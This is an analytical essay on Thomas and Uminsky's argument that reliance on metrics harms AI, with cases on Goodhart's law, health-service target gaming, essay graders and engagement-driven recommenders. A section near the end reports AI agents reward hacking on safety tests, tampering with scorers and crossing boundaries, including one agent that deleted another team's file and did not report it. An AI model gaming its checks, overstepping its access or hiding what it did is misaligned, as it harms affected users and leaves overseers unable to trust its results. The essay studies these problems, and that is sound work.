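# Thomas and Uminsky on reliance on metrics as a fundamental problem for AI

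## What Thomas and Uminsky argue, and the terms they use

A metric is anything that people measure and express as a number, from a model's error rate to the hours that users spend watching videos. Schools, hospitals and companies used metrics to judge performance long before artificial intelligence, but AI depends on them unusually heavily. To train a machine-learning model, engineers choose a number and let a computer adjust the model until that number improves. In *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky (2022) argue that AI's ability to improve metrics is also a source of harm. A metric is often only a stand-in for what people care about, so a system that excels at improving the metric may serve the underlying goal badly. Their cases include recommendation systems that promote radical material, an algorithm that got well-loved teachers fired,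 and essay-grading software that gives high marks to elaborate nonsense. They object only to undue reliance on metrics, and they propose ways to use measurement better.

### From blog post to journal article

Both authors are mathematicians by training. Thomas was an early engineer and data scientist at Uber, co-founded fast.ai, which is known for its deep learning course, and was the founding director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco. Uminsky ran the same university's Data Institute. He moved to the University of Chicago in September 2020 as executive director of its Data Science Institute, according to *David Uminsky*, a profile from the university's Polsky Center.

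The argument first appeared on 24 September 2019 in a post on Thomas's blog, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019). Thomas used cases to illustrate four principles: metrics miss the things that matter most, people will game them, they overemphasize short-term concerns, and many of them record what people do in highly addictive environments. She wrote that she was "not opposed to metrics" and recommended looking at many of them together, listening to first-person accounts, and involving domain experts and the people whom a metric will affect most.

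Thomas and Uminsky then expanded the post into a paper, drew more on earlier academic work, and turned the advice into a framework of three remedies. They released the paper as a preprint in February 2020. It had its present title by March, when a reader's summary, *Challenges with simple metrics in machine learning* (2020), cited it under that name. The journal *Patterns* published the revised article in May 2022.

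The 2022 article keeps the earlier version's three remedies, which are to use a slate of metrics (several numbers side by side, with no single overall score), accompany the numbers with qualitative accounts, and involve a range of stakeholders. It adds a fourth, external audits, in which people independent of an organization test its algorithms.

The two versions also differ in how they state the central claim. In the 2020 abstract, Thomas and Uminsky describe a "fundamental contradiction" for AI development, and in that version's conclusion they attribute the problem to *solely* optimizing metrics. The overview of the 2022 article describes a "grand contradiction" in which "optimizing metrics results in far from optimal outcomes", with no "solely". Taken literally, that criticism would apply to nearly all of machine learning, including the many models that work well. The summary beside it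 is more careful and attributes the problem to the "unthinking pursuit" of metric optimization. This narrower claim is the one that fits the remedies, which include using more metrics.

### Proxies, and a model that was meant to predict strokes

A proxy is a metric used in place of a goal that is hard or impossible to measure directly. Thomas gives everyday examples. The owners of a website want to know what its users like, so they count clicks. A school district wants to know which teachers are effective, so it looks at their students' test scores. A city that wants to know about crime counts arrests. YouTube similarly took hours of viewing as a sign that viewers were happy.

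The gap between the number and the goal is easy to see in these examples, but it can be harder to spot in a dataset. Thomas's main example comes from *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer. They looked at which items in a person's electronic medical record best predict a future stroke. An accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none of them made sense as a cause or warning sign.

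The researchers identified strokes from billing codes, which appear in a patient's chart only if the patient had access to care, decided to see a doctor, received the right tests and got the diagnosis. They had no direct record of the physiological event, in which part of the brain loses its supply of oxygen. Insurance, the cost of a visit, time off work, childcare, and racial and gender bias in diagnosis all affect whether a stroke is recorded. People who see a doctor for a breast lump or a colonoscopy are also more likely to see one for stroke symptoms, so the model had largely learned to pick out heavy users of health care.

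The billing code was a flawed measure of stroke before any training began, so the problem arose without anyone cheating or optimizing the metric very hard. That makes it a good example of a proxy but a poor example of Goodhart's law, on which Thomas and Uminsky base much of their argument.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Policymakers at the time wanted to slow inflation, so they looked for quantities that had a stable relationship with it and made them targets for central banks. *Challenges with simple metrics in machine learning* recounts that the relationships then broke down. This might happen, for example, with a target for the amount of money in the economy. If a central bank restrains one kind of lending, banks and borrowers have a reason to move their business into forms that the official total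 leaves out. Growth in the total then slows, but growth in spending and prices may not.

Goodhart wrote, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law*, that an "observed statistical regularity" tends to break down when someone uses it to control something. Campbell's law, a similar principle about how social indicators become corrupt when decisions depend on them, probably came first, with formulations that go back to 1969.

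The version most people know is later and shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997, and Thomas and Uminsky use nearly the same words. It is broader than the original because it covers any measure. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities, one that policymakers could steer and one that they cared about. After the relationship collapsed, the central bank could still count money accurately, but it could no longer infer much about inflation from the count.

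The economics writer Dan Davies objects to this kind of stretching. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he points out that a direct measurement of an output is neither a statistical regularity nor a proxy for anything. He would rather call "teaching to the test", a standard example of Goodhart's law, "not testing the right thing". If a test was a bad measure from the start, as with the stroke model, the cure is a better test, but if it was a good measure until people's jobs came to depend on it, a better test may fail in the same way.

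### From the law to machine learning

Thomas and Uminsky connect Goodhart's law to AI through the way that training works. A machine-learning model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, usually written θ. Training means searching for the values of θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is one of n training examples, such as a patient's medical record, and yᵢ is its recorded answer, such as whether the chart shows a stroke. The model's prediction is f_θ(xᵢ), and ℓ measures how wrong that prediction is. The loss function L, which Thomas and Uminsky call the cost function, is the average of ℓ over the n examples.

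Training a machine learning model consists of reducing L, so the measure is the target by definition, whereas in a school or a bank someone has to decide to turn a measure into a target. This is why Thomas and Uminsky write that current AI approaches have "weaponized" Goodhart's law. *Challenges with simple metrics in machine learning* also argues that the law should apply with more force to algorithms, because it came from observing people and algorithms optimize more efficiently than people do.

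The step correctly shows that the loss is a target, but that is only half of the law. Showing that the loss also stops being a good measure requires a mechanism. In Goodhart's case, people changed their behavior. Ordinary training has no equivalent, since old hospital records stay the same however long a computer trains on them. Training can instead lead to overfitting, where the model matches the quirks of its training examples, so that L keeps falling while accuracy on new cases stalls or gets worse. Engineers know this problem well and check for it by testing on data that they kept out of training. People react later, once the model is in use and they have worked out what it rewards.

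The formula also helps show the different places where a proxy can enter. In the stroke example it entered through y, so a model with a loss of zero would have reproduced the billing codes perfectly and still predicted the wrong thing.

It can also enter through ℓ, because any rule for scoring errors has priorities built into it, whether or not the engineers who choose the rule notice them. *Challenges with simple metrics in machine learning* lists some of the choices involved: whether a partly right answer earns credit, whether a false alarm counts as much as a missed case, and whether many medium errors are as bad as a few large ones.

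Pressure to increase a metric can also enter after training, through how an organization uses the predictions. Suppose a video site trains a model to predict how long each person will watch each video. A smaller loss means only that the predictions are more accurate. The pressure toward more hours of viewing begins when the company decides to rank videos by predicted viewing time. The company could keep the same model and rank the videos differently.

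So "AI optimizes metrics" contains two claims. The first is that training reduces a loss function, which is true almost by definition. The second is that organizations use trained models to raise numbers such as viewing time or test scores. That claim does not follow from the first and needs evidence in each case. Most of the harms that Thomas and Uminsky describe depend on it.

The word "metric" makes the two easy to confuse, and in mathematics it also means a kind of distance. Thomas and Uminsky link all of these rather loosely. In the standard definition, which Arbital gives, a distance takes two elements a and b of a set and returns a non-negative number d(a, b). This number is zero exactly when a and b are the same, and d(a, b) = d(b, a). A distance also satisfies d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c), so a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route from a to c.

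Many loss functions fail this definition. Squared error, one of the most common, gives 1 for the step from 0 to 1 and 1 for the step from 1 to 2, but 4 for the step from 0 to 2, so the two steps together come out shorter than the direct one. A business indicator such as hours watched is even less like a distance, because it doesn't compare two things. The argument requires only a number that somebody is trying to change, so these failures don't weaken it, but they do mean that the mathematical definition adds no support.

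### The argument in steps

Thomas and Uminsky do not lay out their case as a formal argument, but it can take the following form:

1. Current AI approaches work by optimizing metrics, and they are exceptionally effective at it.
2. Any metric is a proxy for what people care about.
3. People, and sometimes AI systems themselves, will game metrics, which means raising the number without achieving what it was meant to track.
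4. Metrics favor the short term over the long term.
5. Many online metrics come from environments that companies have designed to be addictive.
6. Therefore, optimizing metrics leads to results that are far from optimal.

The second premise is stronger here than in the original text. Thomas and Uminsky write that metrics are "often" proxies, and Thomas writes "typically". The weaker wording is easier to defend because some metrics measure a goal directly. A Go program's goal is to win, and its metric can be whether it won. A hospital that counts deaths after surgery is measuring something it cares about directly, even if the count leaves out much else. But with "often" in the premise, the conclusion must also be weaker. Optimizing a metric *can* lead to results far from optimal, and whether it does in a given case depends on how the proxy and the goal are related.

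The third premise also has a condition. Thomas calls gaming "almost inevitable", particularly when metrics have too much power, so the claim is about how much depends on a metric as well as the metric itself.

The premise about the short term is based on what is easy to count. Click-through rates, monthly customer losses and quarterly earnings are available quickly. Thomas contrasts them with an investigative article that took months to research. A publisher can count the clicks on it within a day, but the article may be valuable because it shapes readers' understanding of a complex issue or leads to a change in society years later. This is only a tendency, since researchers measure some things over decades. It is strongest where an organization has to act before slow results come in.

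The fifth premise is the narrowest, because it applies only to online platforms. The other premises concern what happens when someone optimizes a metric, while this one gives a reason to doubt the metric even before anyone optimizes it. If a site's design steers people toward certain clicks, those clicks are weak evidence of what they would choose elsewhere.

In nearly all of the cases behind these premises, people and algorithms cause the harm together. School officials decide how much weight test scores will carry, a formula turns the scores into ratings, and some teachers alter answer sheets. A company chooses viewing time as its metric, a model learns to predict it, and publishers learn what the recommendation system promotes. In every example of gaming in Thomas's original post, it is people who game the metric, not machines.

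AI researchers often have a narrower problem in mind, reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky include it, drawing on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The system may exploit a badly defined reward or a glitch in the simulated world where it trains. Reinforcement learning also supplies the missing step in the argument about training, because the system's own actions generate the scores it learns from, and the measure can fail during training. But fixing reward hacking would not solve most of Thomas and Uminsky's cases. An essay grader can work exactly as its designers intended and still give a high score to a student who has memorized long words.

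## When optimizing a proxy does harm, and how measures are gamed

Thomas and Uminsky's premise that any metric is a proxy has exceptions, because some metrics measure the goal itself. Davies's example in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* is a vaccination program with a target for reducing smallpox. However hard the program pursues its target, the number of cases is still a good measure of how much smallpox there is. Davies also points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

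One of Davies's readers replied that nobody can count smallpox cases directly. A health service counts the cases that doctors detect or report, and managers can lower that count by testing less or by threatening the people who report. So although a direct measure leaves no gap between the number and the goal for an optimizer to exploit, people can still corrupt the count.

Whether a metric is a proxy also depends on whose goal it is meant to measure. The number of smallpox cases directly measures what a smallpox program wants to change, but it is a proxy for a ministry that wants a healthy population. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) explains why broad goals like the ministry's usually need proxies. An institution that has to rank schools, papers or job candidates has limited time and money, so it can't wait for long-term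 results or collect everything relevant. Journal editors would like to know before publication whether a finding will replicate, but that information doesn't exist yet. So the premise is true of most metrics that institutions use to judge people and products.

### When a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to study when optimizing a proxy helps and when it does harm. In the model, the world is a list of features, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the machine raises that proxy as far as resources allow.

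The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reduces the model to two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. The limits are

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Each extra unit of a feature requires twice the resources of the one before, so the total is highest when the two features are balanced. This happens at x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. To maximize x, the machine has to reduce y to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both only about 4.25.

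Whether that counts as harm depends on where the process began. Suppose the machine leaves y alone until resources run out, and only then starts to trade it away:

| | Starting at (3, 3) | Starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True value at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Highest value on the way | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 6, at (4, 2) |
| True value at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Someone who starts at (3, 3) gains a little and then loses much more. Someone who starts at (2, 2) finishes slightly better off, but would have done far better to stop at (4, 2). At that point a small gain in x already reduces y by four times as much, and at the final corner by nineteen times as much, yet the proxy improves steadily throughout.

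Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that if the process settles at a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for any level of true value u, the set of states that resources allow and that are worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. In effect, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either running out of resources or falling below u. Neth's example meets the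 compactness condition, but y cannot fall below 0. If y could fall to −10, the machine would give up those ten units to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would end at −5.68.

They also apply the model to a recommendation system that has to divide limited attention and screen space among advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of the four the designers put into the proxy. But the system starts with a chronological or random ranking that the researchers assume is good for diversity and well-being, so there is a lot of value to lose, as there is for the person at (3, 3).

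Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because the theorem predicts harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness holds for the person at (2, 2), who still ends up ahead because y cannot drop below 0. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, even though a machine that maximizes x will still sacrifice all of y under such a measure.

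He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. Maximizing the proxy then always misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both people, since the best point has 3.32 of y. The best available state without any y is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the true value is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

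Neither condition holds in every case. If true value is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, then putting all resources into y maximizes true value as well as the proxy. The proxy omits x, but the same resources produce more value when spent on y.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion. The model already implies that the optimizer will drive omitted features to their minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. The argument is therefore hard to fault logically, but whether it applies depends on the facts of each case: how much the unmeasured things matter, how well things stand now, and whether anyone will push the proxy to its limit. The theorems describe only the long run, and Neth accepts that using a proxy might be fine if you don't optimize too hard. The argument therefore supports the narrower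 version of Thomas and Uminsky's claim, about undue reliance on metrics, but not the broader one.

Neth also uses the model to estimate what better measurement is worth, by comparing the best possible outcome with the one the proxy produces. The difference here is about 2.4. If finding and maximizing true value would use up less value than that, it is worth doing, even for the person at (2, 2) who gained from the proxy.

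Another way to avoid harm is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the proxy can reach the best state, if each new proxy covers the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they require, and the machine holds all the others constant. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every feature at some point, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers to stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse, which requires less information. But the damage may appear late, or may have a cause other than the optimization.

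Omitted features are only one reason a proxy fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants. In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scores also selects for luck, because an imperfect measure contains noise. In the *extremal* variant, optimization reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds, much as x and true value diverge in Neth's example. In the *causal* variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher changes grades without students learning any more. In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the metric for their own ends. The traditional example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

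### Gaming in the English health service

People in real institutions notice metrics and react to them, which Neth's model leaves out. Thomas and Uminsky take their most detailed evidence of this from Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001, the Department of Health in England published a yearly star rating for each health care organization, which reduced about 50 kinds of targets to a single score. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call the system one of "targets and terror" and check it for three forms of gaming that historians had documented in Soviet industry.

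*Ratchet effects* arise when planners base next year's target on this year's results. A manager who beats a target easily is given a harder one, and so has a reason to beat it only slightly. An earlier study found this pattern in English health care costs in the 1990s.

*Threshold effects* arise because a target gives people below it a reason to improve and people above it a reason to relax. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and aimed to meet that figure but not exceed it. Critics alleged that some met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer.

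*Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of something nobody measures. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

Some of the gaming was cruder. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Response time is close to what patients want, so this is a case of people corrupting a fairly direct measure, as Davies's reader warned.

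The best-known target required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target. In 2002/03, according to official figures, 139 of 158 hospital organizations saw 90% of their patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported waiting less than four hours. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

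Thomas and Uminsky cite the gap in 2002/03 as a sign of gaming. Bevan and Hood list it under problems of measurement. It could also have arisen without gaming, since patients may misremember how long they waited or count from a different moment. The survey figure rose by eight points in two years, so patients seem to have experienced at least part of the improvement.

Bevan and Hood estimate from several investigations that 7% to 33% of organizations gamed their targets, a significant minority even with managers' jobs at stake. The reported gains were also large. By March 2003 almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood concluded that they couldn't tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

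Later studies are more favorable to the targets. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital organizations in England and found dramatic reductions in emergency waits between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. In a 2009 *BMJ* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan himself answered no and defended the system.

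Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target brought both benefit and distortion. The target applied everywhere at once, so they had no unaffected hospitals for comparison. Instead, they used the large spike in departures at exactly four hours to estimate what waiting times would have been without the target. It cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, and many of the extra admissions seem to have been made only to meet the target. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

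Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. After a year, the reduction was 3%. Gruber and colleagues credit the shorter waits, because the benefit varied with how ill patients were but not with how crowded the wards were. Their estimate depends on the patients staff hurried through before the deadline being otherwise similar to the rest, which they checked using patients' recorded characteristics.

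People gamed this metric, but pursuing it probably still saved lives. Gruber and colleagues quote a nurse who recalled patients spending 12 hours on trolleys before the targets. A department in that condition is like the person who starts at (2, 2), who benefits from optimizing even a crude proxy.

### Test scores and essay grades

In American schools, gaming could harm people who took no part in it. Thomas and Uminsky write that as education policy came to rely on test scores to judge teachers, scandals broke out in Georgia, Texas, Virginia and other states over teachers and principals who had altered students' scores. Such cheating can hurt the next teacher if the district rates teachers by how much their students improve. Suppose a class deserves 50 points, but someone changes the answer sheets to raise its score to 65. If an honest teacher then brings the class up to 60, that teacher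 will be rated on a five-point drop even though the students gained ten points.

Thomas and Uminsky suggest that something like this happened in Washington, D.C., where the school district dismissed a teacher others had described as "creative and motivating". The dismissal and the praise are established, but the link between earlier cheating and the low rating was only a suspicion. Thomas and Uminsky write more cautiously that teachers who don't cheat "may be penalized". A rating based on one class in one year can also be low by chance. The case is good evidence that a score can conflict with what observers see in the classroom, but weaker evidence of gaming.

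Thomas and Uminsky also discuss automatic essay grading software, which at least 22 US states used when they wrote. It relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and computer-generated gibberish with enough sophisticated words scored well. This shows that a student could fool the software, but not how many did. For evidence about real students, they cite a 2018 study by Ramineni and Williamson, in which the software gave essays from mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did. Thomas and Uminsky suggest that the students may have memorized chunks of text. That is one possible explanation, but the software might also have overvalued long essays and advanced vocabulary that students wrote honestly.

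In that case the grader would be a poor proxy that nobody had gamed, like the billing codes for stroke. Stricter exam rules might stop students from reciting memorized passages but would not fix a grader that scores length rather than quality. These results also apply to software that scores surface features, but a language model that grades essays may have different weaknesses.

### AI systems that game their own tests

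People gamed the measures in all of these cases, but AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now do so too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. Its reward hacking test measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

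Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All 20 models tested faced the same scenarios, so the spread comes from differences between the models, not from the opportunity to cheat. This suggests that developers can change the rate.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute support the same conclusion, although the rates were closer together. The institute asked models to find a hidden "flag" in a computer system without going outside set limits. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers think the cause is how developers train and align their models.

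If so, Thomas and Uminsky's claim that metrics "can, and will, be gamed" needs to be qualified for AI agents. Every model in the institute's tests cheated at least sometimes, but a rate of 0.8% is a much smaller problem than one of 62.8%. A published cheating rate is also a metric, and a developer could lower it by training a model on the test scenarios, without making the model more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

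## Engagement as a measure of what people want

Thomas and Uminsky's two remaining premises are that metrics overemphasize the short term, and that many online metrics come from environments that companies have engineered to be addictive. Their main example for both is the recommendation system, the software that chooses which videos or posts a person sees next. These systems depend on engagement, meaning what users do on a platform, such as clicking, watching and coming back. Companies treat engagement as a sign of what users want.

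### From clicks to watch time

A recommender on a large platform usually works in two stages. It first cuts millions of items down to a few hundred candidates, often by finding things that similar users watched. A model then predicts how this user would respond to each candidate, and the system ranks the candidates by a score such as

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(share) + w₃ · (expected minutes watched)

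When people at the company choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, they decide which behavior counts as evidence that somebody wants an item.

Before 2012, YouTube relied mainly on clicks. Suppose 80% of people who see one video's title click on it and watch for an average of one minute, while 30% of people who see another video's title click on it and watch for an average of ten. A ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, which rewards misleading titles. A ranking by expected viewing time reverses the order, because the first video averages 0.8 minutes of viewing per person who sees its title and the second averages 3. YouTube moved to watch time in 2012 for this kind of reason. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%.

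YouTube depends on engagement, yet it gave up a fifth of its views to switch to a better measure, watch time. This counts against any claim that metrics always lead companies to favor the quickest result. Watch time is still a fairly short-term measure, though, since YouTube can record it the same day.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who later founded the watchdog group AlgoTransparency, argued that watch time rewarded conspiracy theories. A viewer who comes to believe that the rest of the media is lying has less reason to go elsewhere, and so watches more YouTube. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

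Thomas and Uminsky recount Chaslot's best-known evidence, which comes from one week in April 2019. He collected 84,695 videos and counted each one's views and the number of channels from which YouTube recommended it. The Russian state broadcaster RT was an extreme outlier. YouTube recommended its video about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election from a very wide range of other channels. Chaslot concluded that Russians had become adept at manipulating YouTube's algorithm.

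The data can't support that conclusion. They show where recommendations appeared but not how RT obtained them. Hundreds of news channels were covering the same subject that week, so the video might have appeared beside many of their videos without any manipulation. The count also leaves out how many people saw each recommendation, which depends on their viewing histories. The video had only about 55,000 views, so few people seem to have followed the recommendations. Chaslot was worried about a gradual effect over many such videos, which data from a single week could not have shown.

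YouTube had already rejected Chaslot's methods and conclusions in 2018, when *The Guardian* published an earlier analysis. The company said its recommendations reflected what people search for and choose to watch. This defense is weak because it assumes that what people watch shows what they want, which is the point in dispute.

YouTube later changed its measure in a way that partly concedes the criticism. Goodrow describes surveys that ask viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. YouTube counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, it also trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. This can distinguish time that viewers enjoyed from time they regretted, but it doesn't address conspiracy theory videos that their viewers love.

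### Wells Fargo and the short term

Thomas and Uminsky's main example of short-termism outside AI is the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by cross-selling, or how many of its products each customer used. Managers pressured employees intensely to raise the number, and employees opened as many as 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. The bank's own review described these accounts as *potentially* unauthorized.

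This looks more like gaming than short-termism. An account that the customer never asked for raises the count without deepening any relationship. The metric isn't especially short-term, since a family that takes out a mortgage, a savings account and a credit card over twenty years would score well on it. But the pressure on employees was short-term, because they had to meet sales targets soon, while the damage to the bank's reputation came years later.

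Measuring over a longer period would have helped a little. If the bank had counted only accounts that customers were still using after a year, it would have excluded many of the fake ones. But employees under the same pressure could have moved small sums through the accounts to make them look active, so a longer period makes this kind of gaming harder but doesn't remove the pressure that causes it.

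Thomas and Uminsky's other evidence for the premise is weaker. They expect YouTube's promotion of flat-earth theories and white supremacy to damage users' trust in the long run, but they cite no measurement of trust. They also report that years of scandal have made it harder for Facebook to recruit engineers, but those scandals included privacy violations and political manipulation, which had causes besides the pursuit of engagement.

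### Junk food and dark patterns

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compares recommendation algorithms to an automated school cafeteria that has detected that children like sugar, fat and salt. It serves another plate of such food as soon as a child finishes the last one, and as the children get used to the food, it becomes sweeter, fattier and saltier. Thomas and Uminsky add that people online live in the equivalent of a food desert, without nutrition labels.

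The cafeteria comparison contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that sales figures do not accurately reflect what the children want, which could be true even if the menu never changed. The second is that the menu gets steadily more extreme and shifts the children's tastes in the same direction.

Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2019 study by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, *Dark Patterns at Scale*, as evidence that online environments are manipulative. A dark pattern is a design that pushes users toward choices they might not otherwise make, for instance by hiding how to cancel an order. The researchers crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them (11.1%). More popular sites were more likely to have them.

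The crawl looked for patterns in page text, so it would have missed tricks that rely on images or layout, and the true share is probably higher. Even so, it found nothing on almost nine in ten sites. It also studied shops, which usually aim to make a sale, while the premise is about clicks and viewing time on platforms that people find hard to leave. The study shows that manipulative design is common enough to distort some business data, but not that recommendation feeds are addictive.

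### How engagement can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, express the argument mathematically. Their example is a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, each user has two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Four quantities describe a session:

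- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item before system 2 can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

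A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested and gains v − W from each item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

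S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't visit at all.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| any higher | 0 | 0 |

Sessions double in length, which looks to the platform like steady improvement, but the user's benefit falls to zero and the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

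Suppose the platform instead leaves p at 0 and improves its content so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Sessions again grow from 5 items to 10, but the benefit also grows from 5 to 10. Someone looking only at session length couldn't tell this platform from the one whose users are about to leave.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so in practice the two often change together. If v rises by 0.8 times p in the same example, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.9, where sessions are longest at about 13.6 items. Some moreishness is good for this user, but a platform that tunes for engagement goes far past the best point.

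This supports the premise about the short term better than Wells Fargo does. A company can't see the problem in the length of today's session, but it can get some evidence from whether the user returns next month, because system 2 makes that choice. A company that tracked return visits would at least learn when S had fallen below zero, though it still could not tell a benefit of 1 from a benefit of 10.

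The model also shows that a platform can do harm even when its only goal is to make its users happy, because it treats their behavior as their preference. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, emphasizes money more. Advertisers pay for most recommendations, so companies have a reason to choose proxies that favor profitable preferences, and even to cultivate such preferences in their users. A platform can have both problems, but better data about what users value would fix only the first.

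Kleinberg and colleagues draw two distinctions that the cafeteria comparison does not. They hold that online content can be like salad as well as like chips, so autoplay, for example, may be harmless with one kind and harmful with the other. They also distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes how much a person gets from consuming more, or from stopping. Of the two, their argument requires only moreishness, the weaker idea. It also assumes that the reflective self is the real one, though some people would say that an evening of silly videos was exactly what they wanted.

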